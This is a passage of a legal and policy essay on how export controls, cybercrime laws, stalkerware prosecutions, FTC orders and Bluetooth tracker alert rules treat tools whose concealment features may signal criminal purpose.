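The US Commerce Department proposed its version of the controls in May 2015, in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada. The proposal expressly covered penetration-testing products, which security staff use to attack their own networks and find weaknesses. It also set a policy of "presumptive denial" for any product that had or supported a rootkit or a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker. One kind of concealment, the rootkit, would therefore have created a presumption against granting an export licence, but not a presumption of guilt.

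Nearly 300 comments arrived. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), from the department's export-control office, many commenters said that the entries covered far more than anyone intended, that they burdened legitimate business, and that the control on development technology could cripple research. The department gave up on the proposal. American negotiators went back to Wassenaar, failed to win narrower wording in 2016, and got three changes in December 2017:

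- The control on products that operate or communicate with intrusion software shrank to those for its "command and control".
- Technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents became exempt.
- Products limited to basic software updates became exempt too.

These changes left the definition of intrusion software as it was, and Hinck doubted that they fixed its breadth. The American rule of 2021 also kept the definition, including its words about avoiding detection, but added a licence exception that lets companies export to most destinations. Some buyers don't qualify, including many foreign governments. An exporter also loses the exception if it "knows or has reason to know" that someone will use the item against a computer system without the owner's authorisation. The rule made the definition workable partly by considering what the exporter knew, although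 Wassenaar's members had tried to avoid judging intent eight years earlier.

### Laws that turn on purpose

The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires its parties to criminalise making and selling certain tools. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, follows it closely.

| Law | What the tool must be | What the person must intend or believe |
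|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | A device or program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" computer offences | That someone will use it to commit one |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime, Article 11 | Almost the same wording | The same |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Any article, including a program or data | That someone will use it to commit a computer offence or help with one; for suppliers, a belief that this is likely is enough |
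| German Criminal Code, section 202c | A program whose purpose is to commit certain computer offences | That the making or selling prepares such an offence |

The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), which isn't binding but helps in applying the treaty, describes how the drafters of Article 6 argued at length over dual-use tools and rejected two options. If the offence covered only tools with no use except crime, prosecutors could hardly ever prove it. If it covered every tool and depended only on the seller's intent, it would cover ordinary products too. The drafters settled on tools whose primary purpose, judged objectively, is to commit an offence, and they expected this to exclude most dual-use tools. Prosecutors must also prove criminal intent. The article doesn't apply to tools for authorised testing or for protecting a system.

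Britain dropped the first of these two requirements. Section 3A covers any article, even an ordinary program, so liability depends entirely on the seller's state of mind. Security firms have reason to worry about the word "likely", since anyone who publishes a popular testing tool can guess that some of its users will be criminals. Whether criminal use is "likely" when most of a tool's users are honest is a question of degree that the Act doesn't settle.

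After section 202c of Germany's criminal code took effect in 2007, a manager at a security company, a university teacher and a Linux user complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that it made criminals of them. In May 2009 the court refused to take up their complaints because, as it read the section, they weren't at risk of prosecution. A program falls under the section only if its maker developed or altered it intending it to be used for crime, and only if that intention shows outwardly, such as in the program's form or in advertising and sales practices that plainly aim at illegal use. Being suitable for crime isn't enough. Somebody who obtains real malware to test a client's defences, with the client's consent, isn't preparing an offence.

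None of the four provisions mentions concealment. Some of them don't clearly cover a program that only disguises other programs. Such a program breaks into nothing itself, so a defendant could argue that it isn't designed for "committing" an intrusion. The British wording also covers helping with an offence, which leaves less room for that argument.

The United States has no general offence of selling hacking tools, although a statute covers devices for secret interception. Prosecutors have usually charged sellers with conspiracy or with aiding and abetting their customers' crimes. Both charges require proof of what the seller knew and intended.

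### People who sold concealment

Oleg Koshkin ran Crypt4U, a "crypting" service that hid customers' malware from antivirus software. A federal jury in Connecticut convicted him in June 2021 of conspiracy and of aiding and abetting computer fraud and abuse. A judge later sentenced him to 48 months in prison (*Russian National Sentenced for Providing Crypting Service for Kelihos Botnet*, 2021).

Koshkin's marketing left little doubt about his intent. According to the US Department of Justice's *Russian National Convicted of Charges Relating to Kelihos Botnet*, he advertised on his websites that he could make malicious software "fully undetectable" and listed the kinds he could handle, including botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and programs that record keystrokes or steal passwords. He also built a custom service for one customer, Peter Levashov, whose Kelihos botnet included at least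 50,000 computers when the FBI dismantled it.

*Criminal Complaint* (Phoenix, 2019), an FBI agent's affidavit from the charging stage, describes messages between Levashov and the Crypt4U team. Levashov allegedly paid about $3,000 a month. One member of the team told him that his bots would live longer. Another teased him for dropping out of the world's top three spammers and mentioned having read about him on a security news site. The senders used aliases, so the messages are better evidence of what the team knew than of what Koshkin himself knew. The affidavit also describes a photograph of a Bulgarian passport with Koshkin's face and another man's name. This is also concealment, but it doesn't show which crime, if any, he had in mind.

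In Britain, Goncalo Esteves sold programs for disguising files and ran a website, reFUD.me, where customers could check whether antivirus products would detect their files. In January 2018 he pleaded guilty to two offences under section 3A and to money laundering (Enterprise Times, 2018). The next month a judge sentenced him to two years in prison, according to Computer Weekly.

Esteves advertised reFUD.me as "fast and reliable file scanning" to make sure that a customer's files stayed undetectable to anti-malware software. An honest developer whose software keeps setting off false alarms might want the same service. But Esteves placed the advertisement on a message board well known among cybercriminals. The National Crime Agency's *Cyber criminal made thousands of pounds with product-testing site for hackers* quotes a prosecutor who said that he discussed with customers how to use his software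 "to achieve criminal objectives". Investigators also found that he spent hours teaching them, according to Vice's *The Hacker Training Ground in Suburban Essex*. Like the Backpage staff who coached advertisers, he was giving help that only wrongdoers needed. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide how much the product alone proved about his intent.

### Scan4You on appeal

The case of Ruslans Bondars is the most useful, because an appeals court explained why the evidence was enough to convict him. Bondars and Jurijs Martisevs ran Scan4You, a service that checked files against antivirus products. Legitimate scanning services share what they receive with antivirus companies and warn their users about it. Scan4You promised not to share, according to the US Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service "Scan4you" Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. One customer tested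 malware that thieves then used to steal about 40 million card numbers from a retailer's shops. A jury in Virginia convicted Bondars in May 2018, though it acquitted him of aiding and abetting wire fraud.

In *United States v. Bondars* (2020), the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit called anonymity the "key feature" of Bondars's scanning service. Bondars said that he had built it for legitimate users and had never communicated with customers directly. His lawyers tried to show that people have honest reasons for wanting an anonymous scanner. This argument has some merit, because a company might want to check a confidential file without giving outsiders a copy.

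The judges upheld the convictions in an opinion that doesn't bind later courts. They relied on the reasoning in *United States v. Zambrano* (1985), in which a man had sold blank cards that others turned into counterfeit credit cards. The court in that case inferred his intent from the fact that nobody would have bought the cards for a lawful use. In likelihood-ratio terms, the harmless rate was close to zero. This inference is strong when it holds, but a scanner's anonymity doesn't establish that it has no honest customers.

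There was also other evidence of intent. Martisevs testified that he and Bondars used Scan4You on their own malware and knew they were committing crimes, and their messages supported his testimony. They advertised on hacker forums, advertised other people's malware on their own site, and made agreements with prolific hackers. The judges also counted it against Bondars that he billed the service as a "malware scan", but this is weak evidence because an honest scanning service could use the same description.

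Bondars and Martisevs also hid behind aliases. Their messages provided evidence for the middle steps of the *Myers* chain, which lead from hiding to guilt about the crime charged. Jerome Jackson had left no such record of what he was running from. When Martisevs heard that American authorities were investigating Scan4You, Bondars replied that they needed to be discreet. The two discussed scaling back after a business partner was arrested in Britain, and again after an article named their service as perhaps the best known of its kind for criminals.

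An appeals court views the facts in the light most favourable to the government, so the opinion establishes that all this evidence together was sufficient, but not which part persuaded the jury.

In May 2025, American and Dutch authorities seized the domains of AVCheck, another scanner for malware authors, and of several crypting services. US prosecutors said agents had made undercover purchases and linked the services to known ransomware groups through email addresses and other data. Much of the evidence again concerned the services' customers. But a seizure requires much less proof than a conviction and doesn't establish what any particular operator knew.

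### A dual-use tool and its seller

Taylor Huddleston, a programmer from Arkansas, sold NanoCore, a program for controlling another person's computer remotely. Administrators use products like that every day. Huddleston said that NanoCore was for them, and his lawyer argued that he wasn't responsible for what customers did. After Huddleston was charged, Mark Rumold, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Krebs on Security (2017) that such cases depend on intent and that no precise set of facts marks where lawful selling becomes conspiracy.

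Huddleston changed his plea to guilty after prosecutors produced logs of his Skype conversations, Krebs on Security (2018) reported. In July 2017 he signed a statement admitting that he had intended malicious use, according to IBTimes UK's *What is NanoCore?*. He received a 33-month prison sentence for aiding and abetting computer intrusions.

NanoCore did have covert features. The US Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* stresses that its users could switch on a victim's webcam without the victim noticing, and it is hard to see why an office administrator would need that. But Huddleston's other product, Net Seal, was licensing software, which honest developers buy to stop people copying their programs. His customer Zachary Shames used it to protect a keystroke recorder that he sold to 3,000 people and that infected 16,000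 computers. Net Seal didn't need to hide anything from those victims to be useful to Shames.

### What convicted the sellers

Koshkin and Esteves differed from the makers of commercial protectors in how they advertised, whom they dealt with and what they told buyers. Commercial protectors also help software avoid scanners, and both malware authors and game publishers buy them. If providing that function were itself the crime, the makers of these protectors would be committing it too.

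Concealment still mattered, partly because it was the act of assistance. American law on aiding and abetting requires an act that furthers the crime and an intent to make the crime happen. Disguising Levashov's malware was plainly such an act, but proving intent required the other evidence. The kind of concealment on offer also affected who was likely to buy it. A promise to hide botnets from antivirus software attracts hardly any honest customers, unlike a general promise to protect code, so it is much stronger evidence of malicious intent even if the two products do nearly the same thing to a file.

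Four convictions can't establish that concealment alone would never be enough to convict. Prosecutors presumably pick cases in which the seller talked freely and left incriminating messages, and two of the four defendants pleaded guilty. A seller who advertises blandly, keeps no logs and never asks what customers do with the tool would be harder to convict. In Britain, prosecutors could try to prove that the seller believed criminal use was likely. In the United States, they would probably have to prove wilful blindness.

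## What have stalkerware cases decided about covert monitoring?

Making or selling equipment designed mainly for secret eavesdropping has been a crime in the United States since 1968. Prosecutors now use this law, section 2512 of the federal criminal code, against makers of stalkerware, software sold to individuals for secretly monitoring another person's device. Unlike general malware laws, section 2512 makes secrecy part of the offence, so prosecutors don't have to argue that the hiding shows a further harmful purpose.

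The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* punishes anyone who intentionally makes, possesses or sells a device if:

- the design of the device makes it "primarily useful" for intercepting communications;
- the interception in question is "surreptitious";
- the person knows this about the design, or has "reason to know" it;
- the person also knows, or has reason to know, that the device or part of it has travelled or will travel by mail or across state or national borders.

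The maximum sentence is five years. The section exempts communications companies and government bodies acting in the normal course of their work, but not parents or employers.

The words "reason to know" make guilt much easier to prove. A seller who never realized what the product was mainly useful for can still be guilty if the facts should have made it obvious, a standard closer to negligence than to intent. The word "intentionally" applies to the making or selling. Until 1986 the section said "willfully" instead, which courts sometimes read as requiring proof that defendants knew they were breaking the law.

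### When a design is surreptitious

Congress wrote 18 U.S.C. § 2512 with devices in mind whose disguise shows their purpose. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions*, part of a manual for prosecutors, mentions microphones disguised as wristwatches, fountain pens and cigarette packs, and a transmitter shaped like a martini olive. Congress did not prohibit the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events, although they could also pick up private conversations. According to a 1968 Senate report quoted in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Herring* (1991), a device with innocent uses can still be prohibited, but only if it has features that "give predominance to the surreptitious character of its use".

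Under this test, a criminal purpose doesn't make an ordinary device a prohibited one. The same opinion describes the case of a burglar named Schweihs, who made an amplifier that apparently helped him evade the alarm at a Wells Fargo office. The Fifth Circuit reversed his conviction under section 2512 in 1978 because the amplifier would also have worked with a radio or a record player, and nothing in its design suggested secret listening.

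The defendants in *United States v. Herring* sold altered versions of the VideoCipher II, a box for unscrambling satellite television, that received pay channels without a subscription. In 1991, three Eleventh Circuit judges reversed the convictions, partly because the boxes had no specifically secretive features and were designed like lawful ones. The full court vacated that opinion and, in 1993, upheld the convictions. The court relied on a dictionary definition of "surreptitious" as secret and unauthorised, and held that the boxes met it because they picked up the signals without being detected by the television companies.

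An altered descrambler could still be used lawfully to improve the picture, block films by their rating and unscramble channels that needed no subscription. The judges therefore looked at what the alteration had added. Customers paid considerably more for an altered box, and anyone who wanted only the lawful uses would have preferred an ordinary one. Monitoring apps allow a similar comparison, because parents can get visible ones from Google's store. A buyer who chooses a covert app instead does so at least partly for the concealment. The comparison is less damning for apps, though, because some parents also want secrecy, while few people would pay extra for a pirate descrambler and use it only for free channels.

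In *Luis v. Zang* (2016), the Sixth Circuit applied 18 U.S.C. § 2512, which covers devices "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications, to monitoring software. Javier Luis had formed an online relationship with a married woman, and he alleged that her husband used a product from Awareness Technologies to capture their messages. The court held that Luis had adequately alleged that the product met the "primarily useful" standard by claiming that the company marketed it for illegal spying between spouses. The case was at an early stage, when judges assume that a plaintiff's factual claims are true, and one judge dissented.

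Under the same ruling, a product "intercepts" an electronic message only if it acquires the message during transmission, so an app that only copied old messages from a phone's storage might fall outside section 2512 even if it was well hidden. A victim can sue the maker only if the maker took an active part in the interception, as Awareness allegedly did by storing the captured messages on its own servers.

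The court in *Luis* treated marketing as evidence about design, which is reasonable but a little awkward, because the statute deals with advertising separately. It is an offence to advertise any device in a way that promotes its use for surreptitious interception, even if the device is ordinary and has no stealth features. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's manual, this holds even where the advertised recording would be lawful because one party to the conversation consents.

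### StealthGenie and pcTattletale

The first criminal case over a phone-spying app began in September 2014, when the FBI arrested Hammad Akbar in Los Angeles. He ran the Pakistani company behind the app, StealthGenie. A buyer needed physical access to a phone for a few minutes to install the app, and could then read the phone's messages, listen to calls and switch on the microphone to hear conversations within 15 feet. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Pakistani Man Indicted for Selling 'StealthGenie' Spyware App* stresses that the person carrying the phone would not know about the monitoring.

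Akbar's business plan was at least as damaging, because it named the target market as "spousal cheat", meaning people who suspected a partner of cheating. According to the indictment, the ABA Journal reported, more than 65% of users were likely to be watching a romantic partner. Prosecutors also alleged that Akbar and his colleagues had made up the testimonials on their website. He pleaded guilty, paid a $500,000 fine and forfeited the app's source code to the government, VOA reported. He also spent ten days in jail.

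No other stalkerware seller was convicted in the United States for more than eleven years. In June 2021, Homeland Security Investigations began looking into more than 100 websites that sold such apps. One was pcTattletale, which Bryan Fleming ran from Michigan. The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution* describes how an agent posed as a marketing affiliate that November and received four banner ads for the product, including one with the phrase "#1 catch a cheater spy app". Days later, the agent posed as a woman who wanted to install it on her boyfriend's phone, and Fleming offered to help. In January 2022, the agent paid $99.99 for a subscription and confirmed on a test phone that it worked.

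Fleming was arrested in December 2022 and released the next day. He kept the business going until 2024, when a hacker defaced its website and exposed the data of more than 138,000 customers. In January 2026 he pleaded guilty to one count under section 2512.

A federal judge in San Diego sentenced him that April. Smalley's *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time* reports a $5,000 fine and no prison beyond the one day the defendant had already served. CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release* reports the same fine, along with supervised release. Heise online's *Stalkerware sales treated lightly by US court* gives the amount as $5,100 and adds that he had to forfeit assets connected with the crime. The accounts are compatible, since the extra $100 is presumably the standard charge that federal courts impose for a felony.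 Sentencing guidelines had suggested up to six months.

Akbar admitted breaking the law "albeit unknowingly", in the words of The American Bazaar, and Fleming's lawyer said that his client "genuinely had no idea" he was breaking it, as Bitdefender reported. Even if true, this wouldn't have been much of a defence, because liability under the statute depends on whether a seller had reason to know what the design was mainly useful for, and Fleming had explained that to customers in a video.

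### Stealth or marketing?

Both men pleaded guilty, so neither case produced a ruling on how much the stealth features mattered. The public evidence is mostly about marketing, but much of that marketing was about stealth. In his video, Fleming promised that people whose partners installed the app on their phones "won't be able to see it". In making that promise, he described the design, proved that he knew about it, and told buyers whom it would fool. His plea agreement also mentions both covert monitoring and advertising to people who wanted to spy on partners.

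In his most revealing email, Fleming helped a customer hide the purchase itself. She worried in 2019 that it would show up on her boyfriend's credit card receipt, and he replied that it could appear as a "generic computer scan". A neutral billing name might suit any buyer who values privacy, but this customer had told Fleming who was not supposed to notice the purchase.

If stealth alone were enough in practice, we would expect many more prosecutions. Sophos, a security company, drew a comparison with DroidJack, a phone-monitoring tool whose stealth mode also hid it from the phone's list of apps. Its makers advertised it for parents and employers, and although police pursued some of its users, the makers did not seem to be in danger of arrest at the time. Malwarebytes' *pcTattletale founder pleads guilty as US cracks down on stalkerware* (2026) notes that many of Fleming's rivals also present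 their products as tools for parents or employers, and that many hide behind overseas shell companies.

This pattern is weak evidence about what the law requires, since Fleming was an unusually easy target for prosecutors. He lived in Michigan and advertised on YouTube. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told The Record that the companies that had faced any consequences could be counted on one hand. Section 2512 would allow a case against a seller who doesn't openly promote spying but whose app hides from the phone's user. However, a jury would have to decide what the design was primarily useful for without a business plan or a video as evidence. Disclaimers are of little use in deciding this, since Fleming's website also warned customers against unlawful use.

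### The civil cases and their remedies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices without proving intent. Under its statute, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the FTC's main charge against SpyFone was that the company unfairly sold secret monitoring tools that people could not reasonably avoid. Concealment matters under this test, whatever the seller intended, because people can't delete an app or stop using a phone to avoid monitoring they don't know about.

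The remedies changed a lot over three cases. The first was against CyberSpy, which sold RemoteSpy, a program that recorded what people typed on their computers. According to the FTC, CyberSpy advertised it as "100% undetectable" and taught buyers to disguise it as a photo attached to an email. In an early ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2008) found that the program was designed to be installed without the knowledge or consent of the computer's owner or authorised user.

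The *Stipulated Final Order for Permanent Injunction* (2010), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, let CyberSpy keep selling its monitoring software. The order was a settlement in which the company denied breaking the law. It required CyberSpy to disable old versions and stop teaching buyers how to disguise the software. New versions had to show a notice of at least 600 by 400 pixels before installation, get the user's express consent, and put labelled icons on the screen. But a buyer who supplied the computer's administrator password could turn off both the notice and the icons. A husband who set up his wife's laptop, for example, would have that password. The proposal by Bratus and colleagues to control "exfiltration software" had the same weakness.

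The order against Retina-X, announced in 2019, set stricter conditions. The FTC's Andrew Smith explained that the company's apps weren't available from Apple or Google, and that buyers often had to break a phone's security to install them. The FTC's *Decision and Order* prohibited Retina-X from selling any monitoring product that required this. Buyers also had to prove that they were authorised users on the phone's carrier account. They had to declare in writing that they would use the product to monitor their own minor child, or an employee or other adult who had consented in writing, and Retina-X could not write the declaration for them.

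The buyer's paperwork is still a poor barrier. Couples often share a carrier account, and someone willing to spy on a partner will probably also be willing to lie on a form. The icon is harder to get around, because only buyers who declared that they were the parent or guardian of a minor could remove it. Employers, whom the CyberSpy order had let hide the program with network credentials, no longer had that option. (The order defines "child" as someone under 13, so on a literal reading even the parents of a fifteen-year-old couldn't remove the icon. The definition comes from a children's privacy law, and the FTC's own summary simply says "minor child", so this was probably a drafting slip.)

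In 2021, the FTC banned SpyFone and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from the surveillance business instead of letting them continue under conditions. SpyFone had to delete the data it had collected illegally and warn the owners of monitored phones that someone might have been watching them and that their phones might not be secure. These people had never been its customers, and many would not have found out otherwise. The FTC also alleged poor data security and a broken promise to investigate a breach that affected about 2,200 people, so the ban can't be attributed to concealment alone. Zuckerman later asked the FTC to lift the ban, and it refused by a vote of 2–0.

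New York's attorney general used state law for a similar purpose. In February 2023, Patrick Hinchy and 16 companies he controlled, which had promoted monitoring apps such as Highster Mobile, agreed to pay $410,000 and to modify the apps to notify phone owners of the monitoring.

Warning people about stalkerware on their devices can put them in danger. Malwarebytes advises people who find stalkerware that removing it may alert the person spying on them. A notice from SpyFone could also alert an abusive partner who saw it first, or who noticed that the device's owner had reacted by deleting the app at once. This risk is a reason to include advice on what to do next, but not a good reason to withhold the notice.

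### Who may switch the notice off

The app stores' own rules for monitoring apps are stricter than either FTC order that let a company stay in business. Google's policy requires the persistent notification and bars apps for tracking a spouse, even if the spouse agrees. Apple's guidelines require explicit consent and a clear visible or audible signal whenever an app records what a user does.

| Rule | What the person using the device should see | Who may switch it off |
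|---|---|---|
| CyberSpy order, 2010 | A notice before installation, then labelled icons | A buyer with administrator credentials; the person installing it at the computer may also decline the icons |
| Retina-X order, announced 2019 | An icon with the app's name, linked to an explanation | A buyer who declares that they are the parent or guardian of a minor |
| Google's store policy | A persistent notification while the app runs | Nobody |
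| Apple's store guidelines | A request for consent and a clear signal during recording | Nobody |

A store can enforce its rule by removing an app, without proving anything about the maker. But the rule doesn't apply to sideloaded apps, and all the disguised apps that Maier and colleagues found were sideloaded. Such a rule may mostly push covert apps out of the store.

### Parents, employers and a duty to notify

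Parents and employers have a serious argument that some monitoring is lawful and useful. An employer owns the work laptop and may need to protect customers' data. A parent is responsible for a young child who can't judge the risk from strangers online, and some American courts let parents consent to recording on a child's behalf if they reasonably believe it is in the child's interest. A few parents and employers also have a case for keeping the monitoring secret, because a warning icon may lead a teenager to delete the app or move to another phone, and could tip off an employee suspected of theft.

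That argument protects the buyer better than the seller, because a parent's lawful use doesn't change what an app's design makes it primarily useful for. The advertising offence may be even harder on sellers, because the Justice Department's manual accepts that an interception can be both lawful and surreptitious. On that reading, a company could break the law by advertising secret monitoring that parents may legally carry out. The *Herring* definition supports the opposite reading if "secret and unauthorised" requires both conditions. None of the stalkerware cases has settled this, and prosecutors have so far chosen sellers who advertised to suspicious partners.

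Examining intent separates honest sellers from dishonest ones only when the dishonest ones reveal their intent. Fleming did and was caught, but the same test favors a competitor who builds an identical app and markets it to families. Intent is even harder to judge in buyers, since the seller has to rely on their word.

A duty to show a notice works differently, because it makes the app less attractive to buyers who need secrecy, without anyone having to determine a buyer's intent. Take 100 buyers, of whom 65 want to watch a partner, roughly the share alleged for StealthGenie, and the rest are parents and employers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a permanent notice would put off 90% of the first group but only 30% of the second. About 31 buyers would remain, and only 6 or 7 of them, or 21%, would be watching a partner. The result depends on the two groups reacting differently, which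 seems likely, because a visible icon makes the app almost useless for secret spying but matters very little to an employer with written consent.

Whether an app shows a notice is also much easier to check, since an investigator needs only a subscription and a spare phone. The undercover agent needed months of emails and a false identity to document what Fleming was selling and to whom.

But the notice has to reach the right person. The CyberSpy order prohibits marketing the program for installation without the knowledge of the computer's owner, and the SpyFone warning also went to owners. An abuser who bought the phone as a gift, or whose name is on the contract, may be able to claim ownership. A notice that stays on the screen while the app is running is better because it reaches whoever is using the phone.

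Some harmful monitoring would pass that test. A controlling partner can insist on a visible app and punish any attempt to remove it, so the notice only reminds the victim of being watched. Google's ban on tracking spouses covers this case, but a duty to notify alone does not. The test would also rule out secret monitoring by the few parents who have good reasons for it. An exception for them that required only a declaration would be risky, because anyone can claim to be a parent. An exception that required proof of the child's age and expired at 18 would be harder to abuse, but it would give companies more data about children.

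On balance, the duty to notify is the better rule for deciding which monitoring apps companies may sell. But a breach of that duty is a poor basis for punishment on its own, because a missing icon could result from a bug or a phone's settings. A court has good reason to ask what a seller knew before sending them to prison. The evidence from pcTattletale shows that this knowledge can be easy to prove when a seller has been frank with customers.

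## Is a tracker that hides from anti-stalking alerts a stalking tool?

A Bluetooth tracker, such as an Apple AirTag or a Tile, is a small tag that people attach to keys, luggage or a bicycle so they can find them. Most tags can't work out their own position. The tag broadcasts a short radio signal, strangers' phones that pick it up report their location, and the owner looks up the latest report (Delano, Lowell and Prabhu, *DULT Threat Model*, 2026). Tile at first relied on phones running its own app and later added Amazon's Echo and Ring devices, according to TechSpot.

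The same network will locate a tag that someone has slipped into another person's bag. The main safeguard is the anti-stalking alert, which warns phone owners that an unknown tracker is moving with them. A tag that hides from the alert can keep a stalking victim from noticing it, much like the monitoring app that calls itself "WiFi Service". But the alert also warns a thief who has just ridden off on a tagged bicycle, so the bicycle's owner has a good reason to want the tag hidden.

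### How a phone recognises an unknown tag

*Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers* (Ledvina, Eddinger and colleagues, 2026) is the latest version of a joint Apple and Google specification that lets phones detect tags from different manufacturers. A tag is in "near-owner mode" while it is close to one of its owner's devices, and it switches to "separated mode" after more than 30 minutes apart. A looser option lets the tag delay the switch until its owner has also received a newer location. The tag broadcasts its mode to nearby phones in a single bit. A separated tag must broadcast at least every four seconds if its owner can see its location or could have done so in the past 24 hours. A phone that repeatedly detects the same unfamiliar tag can then warn its user, who can make the tag play a sound.

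A fixed broadcast address would make a tag easy for phones to recognise, but it would also let anyone with a Bluetooth scanner follow the tag's owner. The specification therefore has tags change address every 15 minutes when near their owner and only every 24 hours when separated, which gives phones time to recognise a separated tag.

Phones can't warn about every unfamiliar tag, because a commuter may share a train with dozens of them. Ledvina and colleagues worry that false alerts would frighten people or teach them to ignore real ones. But avoiding false alerts also delays warnings to victims. According to the lawsuits described in MacRumors' *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied* (2026), AirTags originally gave no notification for 72 hours, and the delay is now four to eight hours.

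Some victims get little or no warning even when a tag works as designed. Delano and colleagues describe a composite case, based on reports from the field, in which a jealous person tracks their partner's car. Because the couple live together, the tag spends most of its time in near-owner mode, when phones give no alert. So a missing alert doesn't show that anyone tampered with the tag.

The current version of the specification, dated 25 June 2026, is an Internet-Draft, a working document that lapses after six months. It isn't law, and it isn't yet a formal standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group that is supposed to produce a common protocol from it, but progress has been slow. According to the IETF's *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers (dult)*, the group's drafts on how tags should behave and how phones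 should search for them had both expired by spring 2026. Only its analysis of threats was active, and Delano and colleagues updated that in August. They list 14 threats and consider only one, the differences between tracker networks, to have no available mitigation.

### Tile's Anti-Theft Mode

Tile chose not to send automatic alerts. Instead, it offered Scan and Secure, an app feature that lets people search for Tiles moving with them. In February 2023, it let owners hide their tags from that search. Tile's parent company, Life360, justified this in *Tile Anti-Theft Mode* by saying that scans and alerts reveal to thieves that a stolen item contains a tag, which they can then find and throw away.

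Owners who want to hide a Tile from anti-stalking alerts have to give up their anonymity. They submit a government-issued ID and a biometric scan, agree that Tile may give their details to the police without a subpoena, and accept a $1 million penalty if a court convicts them of using a Tile to track someone illegally. Life360's chief executive, Chris Hulls, said the real issue with stalkers was "how do you remove anonymity?" (9to5Mac, *Tile follows Apple's lead with enhanced anti-theft and stalking features*). He also argued that alerts could rarely be both accurate and timely, and that "a good locating device is also a good stalking device" (Gizmodo, *Tile Hopes $1 Million Fine Will Deter Stalkers*).

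He had a point about the alerts, given the delays on AirTags. The evidence about thieves was weaker. When Gizmodo asked about thefts involving Tiles, Life360 said it had no such information, and that customers had asked for a solution because they feared rising crime. Some thieves plausibly scan for tags, but the company didn't show how often.

Schneier (2023) objected in *Fines as a Security System* that a fine won't deter attackers who have no money. A reader of his blog added that many victims of domestic abuse can't bring themselves to take a partner to court even for violence, so convictions over a tracker will be rare. The penalty may also be hard to collect, since American courts often refuse to enforce contract terms that punish rather than compensate.

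A more basic problem is that the identity check helps the police only once somebody suspects a Tile, and Anti-Theft Mode disables the tool that might have raised the suspicion. A woman who already suspects her former husband can ask the police to find out whether he has a verified account, but a woman who has no idea how someone keeps finding her has much less to go on. Anonymity also isn't what protects most stalkers. Delano and colleagues cite figures suggesting that nearly one in five stalkers is a stranger to the victim and over 40% are acquaintances. Verified ID should deter strangers most, while against a partner it mainly provides evidence after the fact.

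Life360 still described the mode on its website in 2026, but gave no figures there for property recovered, stalkers deterred or penalties paid, so readers can't tell from that account whether the trade-off was worthwhile. The company conceded that these safeguards wouldn't end stalking, and called for real-name registration of all small trackers and a ban on devices marketed for secretly tracking people.

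Apple and Google's specification partly avoids the conflict by setting requirements for small tags but only recommendations for large objects, including anything longer than 30 centimetres. A bicycle with a built-in tracker therefore doesn't have to alert a thief, and a bicycle is too big to hide in someone's bag. This doesn't help the owner of a stolen purse, but it seems a better compromise than Tile's because it depends on what a stalker could physically hide rather than what an owner promises.

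### What the courts have decided

None of the rulings so far decides whether Apple or Tile designed its trackers wrongfully.

The main case against Apple, *Hughes v. Apple*, began in 2022. Law & Crime reports that the 38 plaintiffs alleged that AirTags had become stalkers' "weapon of choice" and that Apple had claimed to have "stalker proof" protections. In March 2024 a judge denied Apple's motion to dismiss, according to The Star's *US judge denies Apple's attempt to dismiss a class-action lawsuit* (2024). As in the *Luis v. Zang* ruling, the judge didn't decide whether the allegations were true.

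In March 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent three nationwide classes of people tracked without consent, but the judge refused, as Mealey's *Judge Declines To Certify Class Of AirTag 'Stalking' Victims Suing Apple* (2026) reports. The judge reasoned that state laws differ and that each stalking incident is individual. Victims could still sue separately, and more than 30 lawsuits followed.

These suits rely partly on internal documents in which Apple acknowledged that its safeguards would "deter as opposed to prevent malicious use", which is true of almost any safeguard. Apple's admission that it should have consulted domestic abuse organisations before shipping is more damaging, because that is a precaution it could have taken. Apple also reportedly received more than 40,000 stalking reports in three years. This evidence bears on what Apple knew and whether it was careful enough. It hardly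 shows that Apple wanted stalkers as customers, but a negligence claim doesn't require that.

The 2023 class action against Tile, Life360 and Amazon is also about negligence and defective design. According to TechSpot, the plaintiffs say the companies should have foreseen the stalking, and point to comments under Tile's advertisements in which people openly discussed tracking women.

On 3 March 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile, Inc* (2026) on whether two of the plaintiffs, Melissa Broad and a woman suing as Jane Doe, had agreed to terms of service that Tile emailed to its customers in October 2023. The terms required an arbitrator to resolve nearly all disputes, including disputes about whether a claim belonged in arbitration. The lower court had found that neither woman had agreed. The Ninth Circuit held that both had, because the email gave them adequate notice and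 they kept using the app. It sent their claims to an arbitrator and left every other issue open.

Doe had never seen the email. She downloaded the app in March 2024 to run Scan and Secure because she thought someone was following her with a Tile, and the court treated this as agreement to the new terms. One of Goldman's criticisms in *Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email* is that the judges didn't ask whether Tile's earlier terms allowed changes by email. The opinion is marked as non-precedential, although TechSpot called it a high-stakes precedent, and the judges added that a mass email won't be sufficient notice in every case. Still, victims who already have a Tile account may lose the right to sue in court if they use the company's only check for hidden tags.

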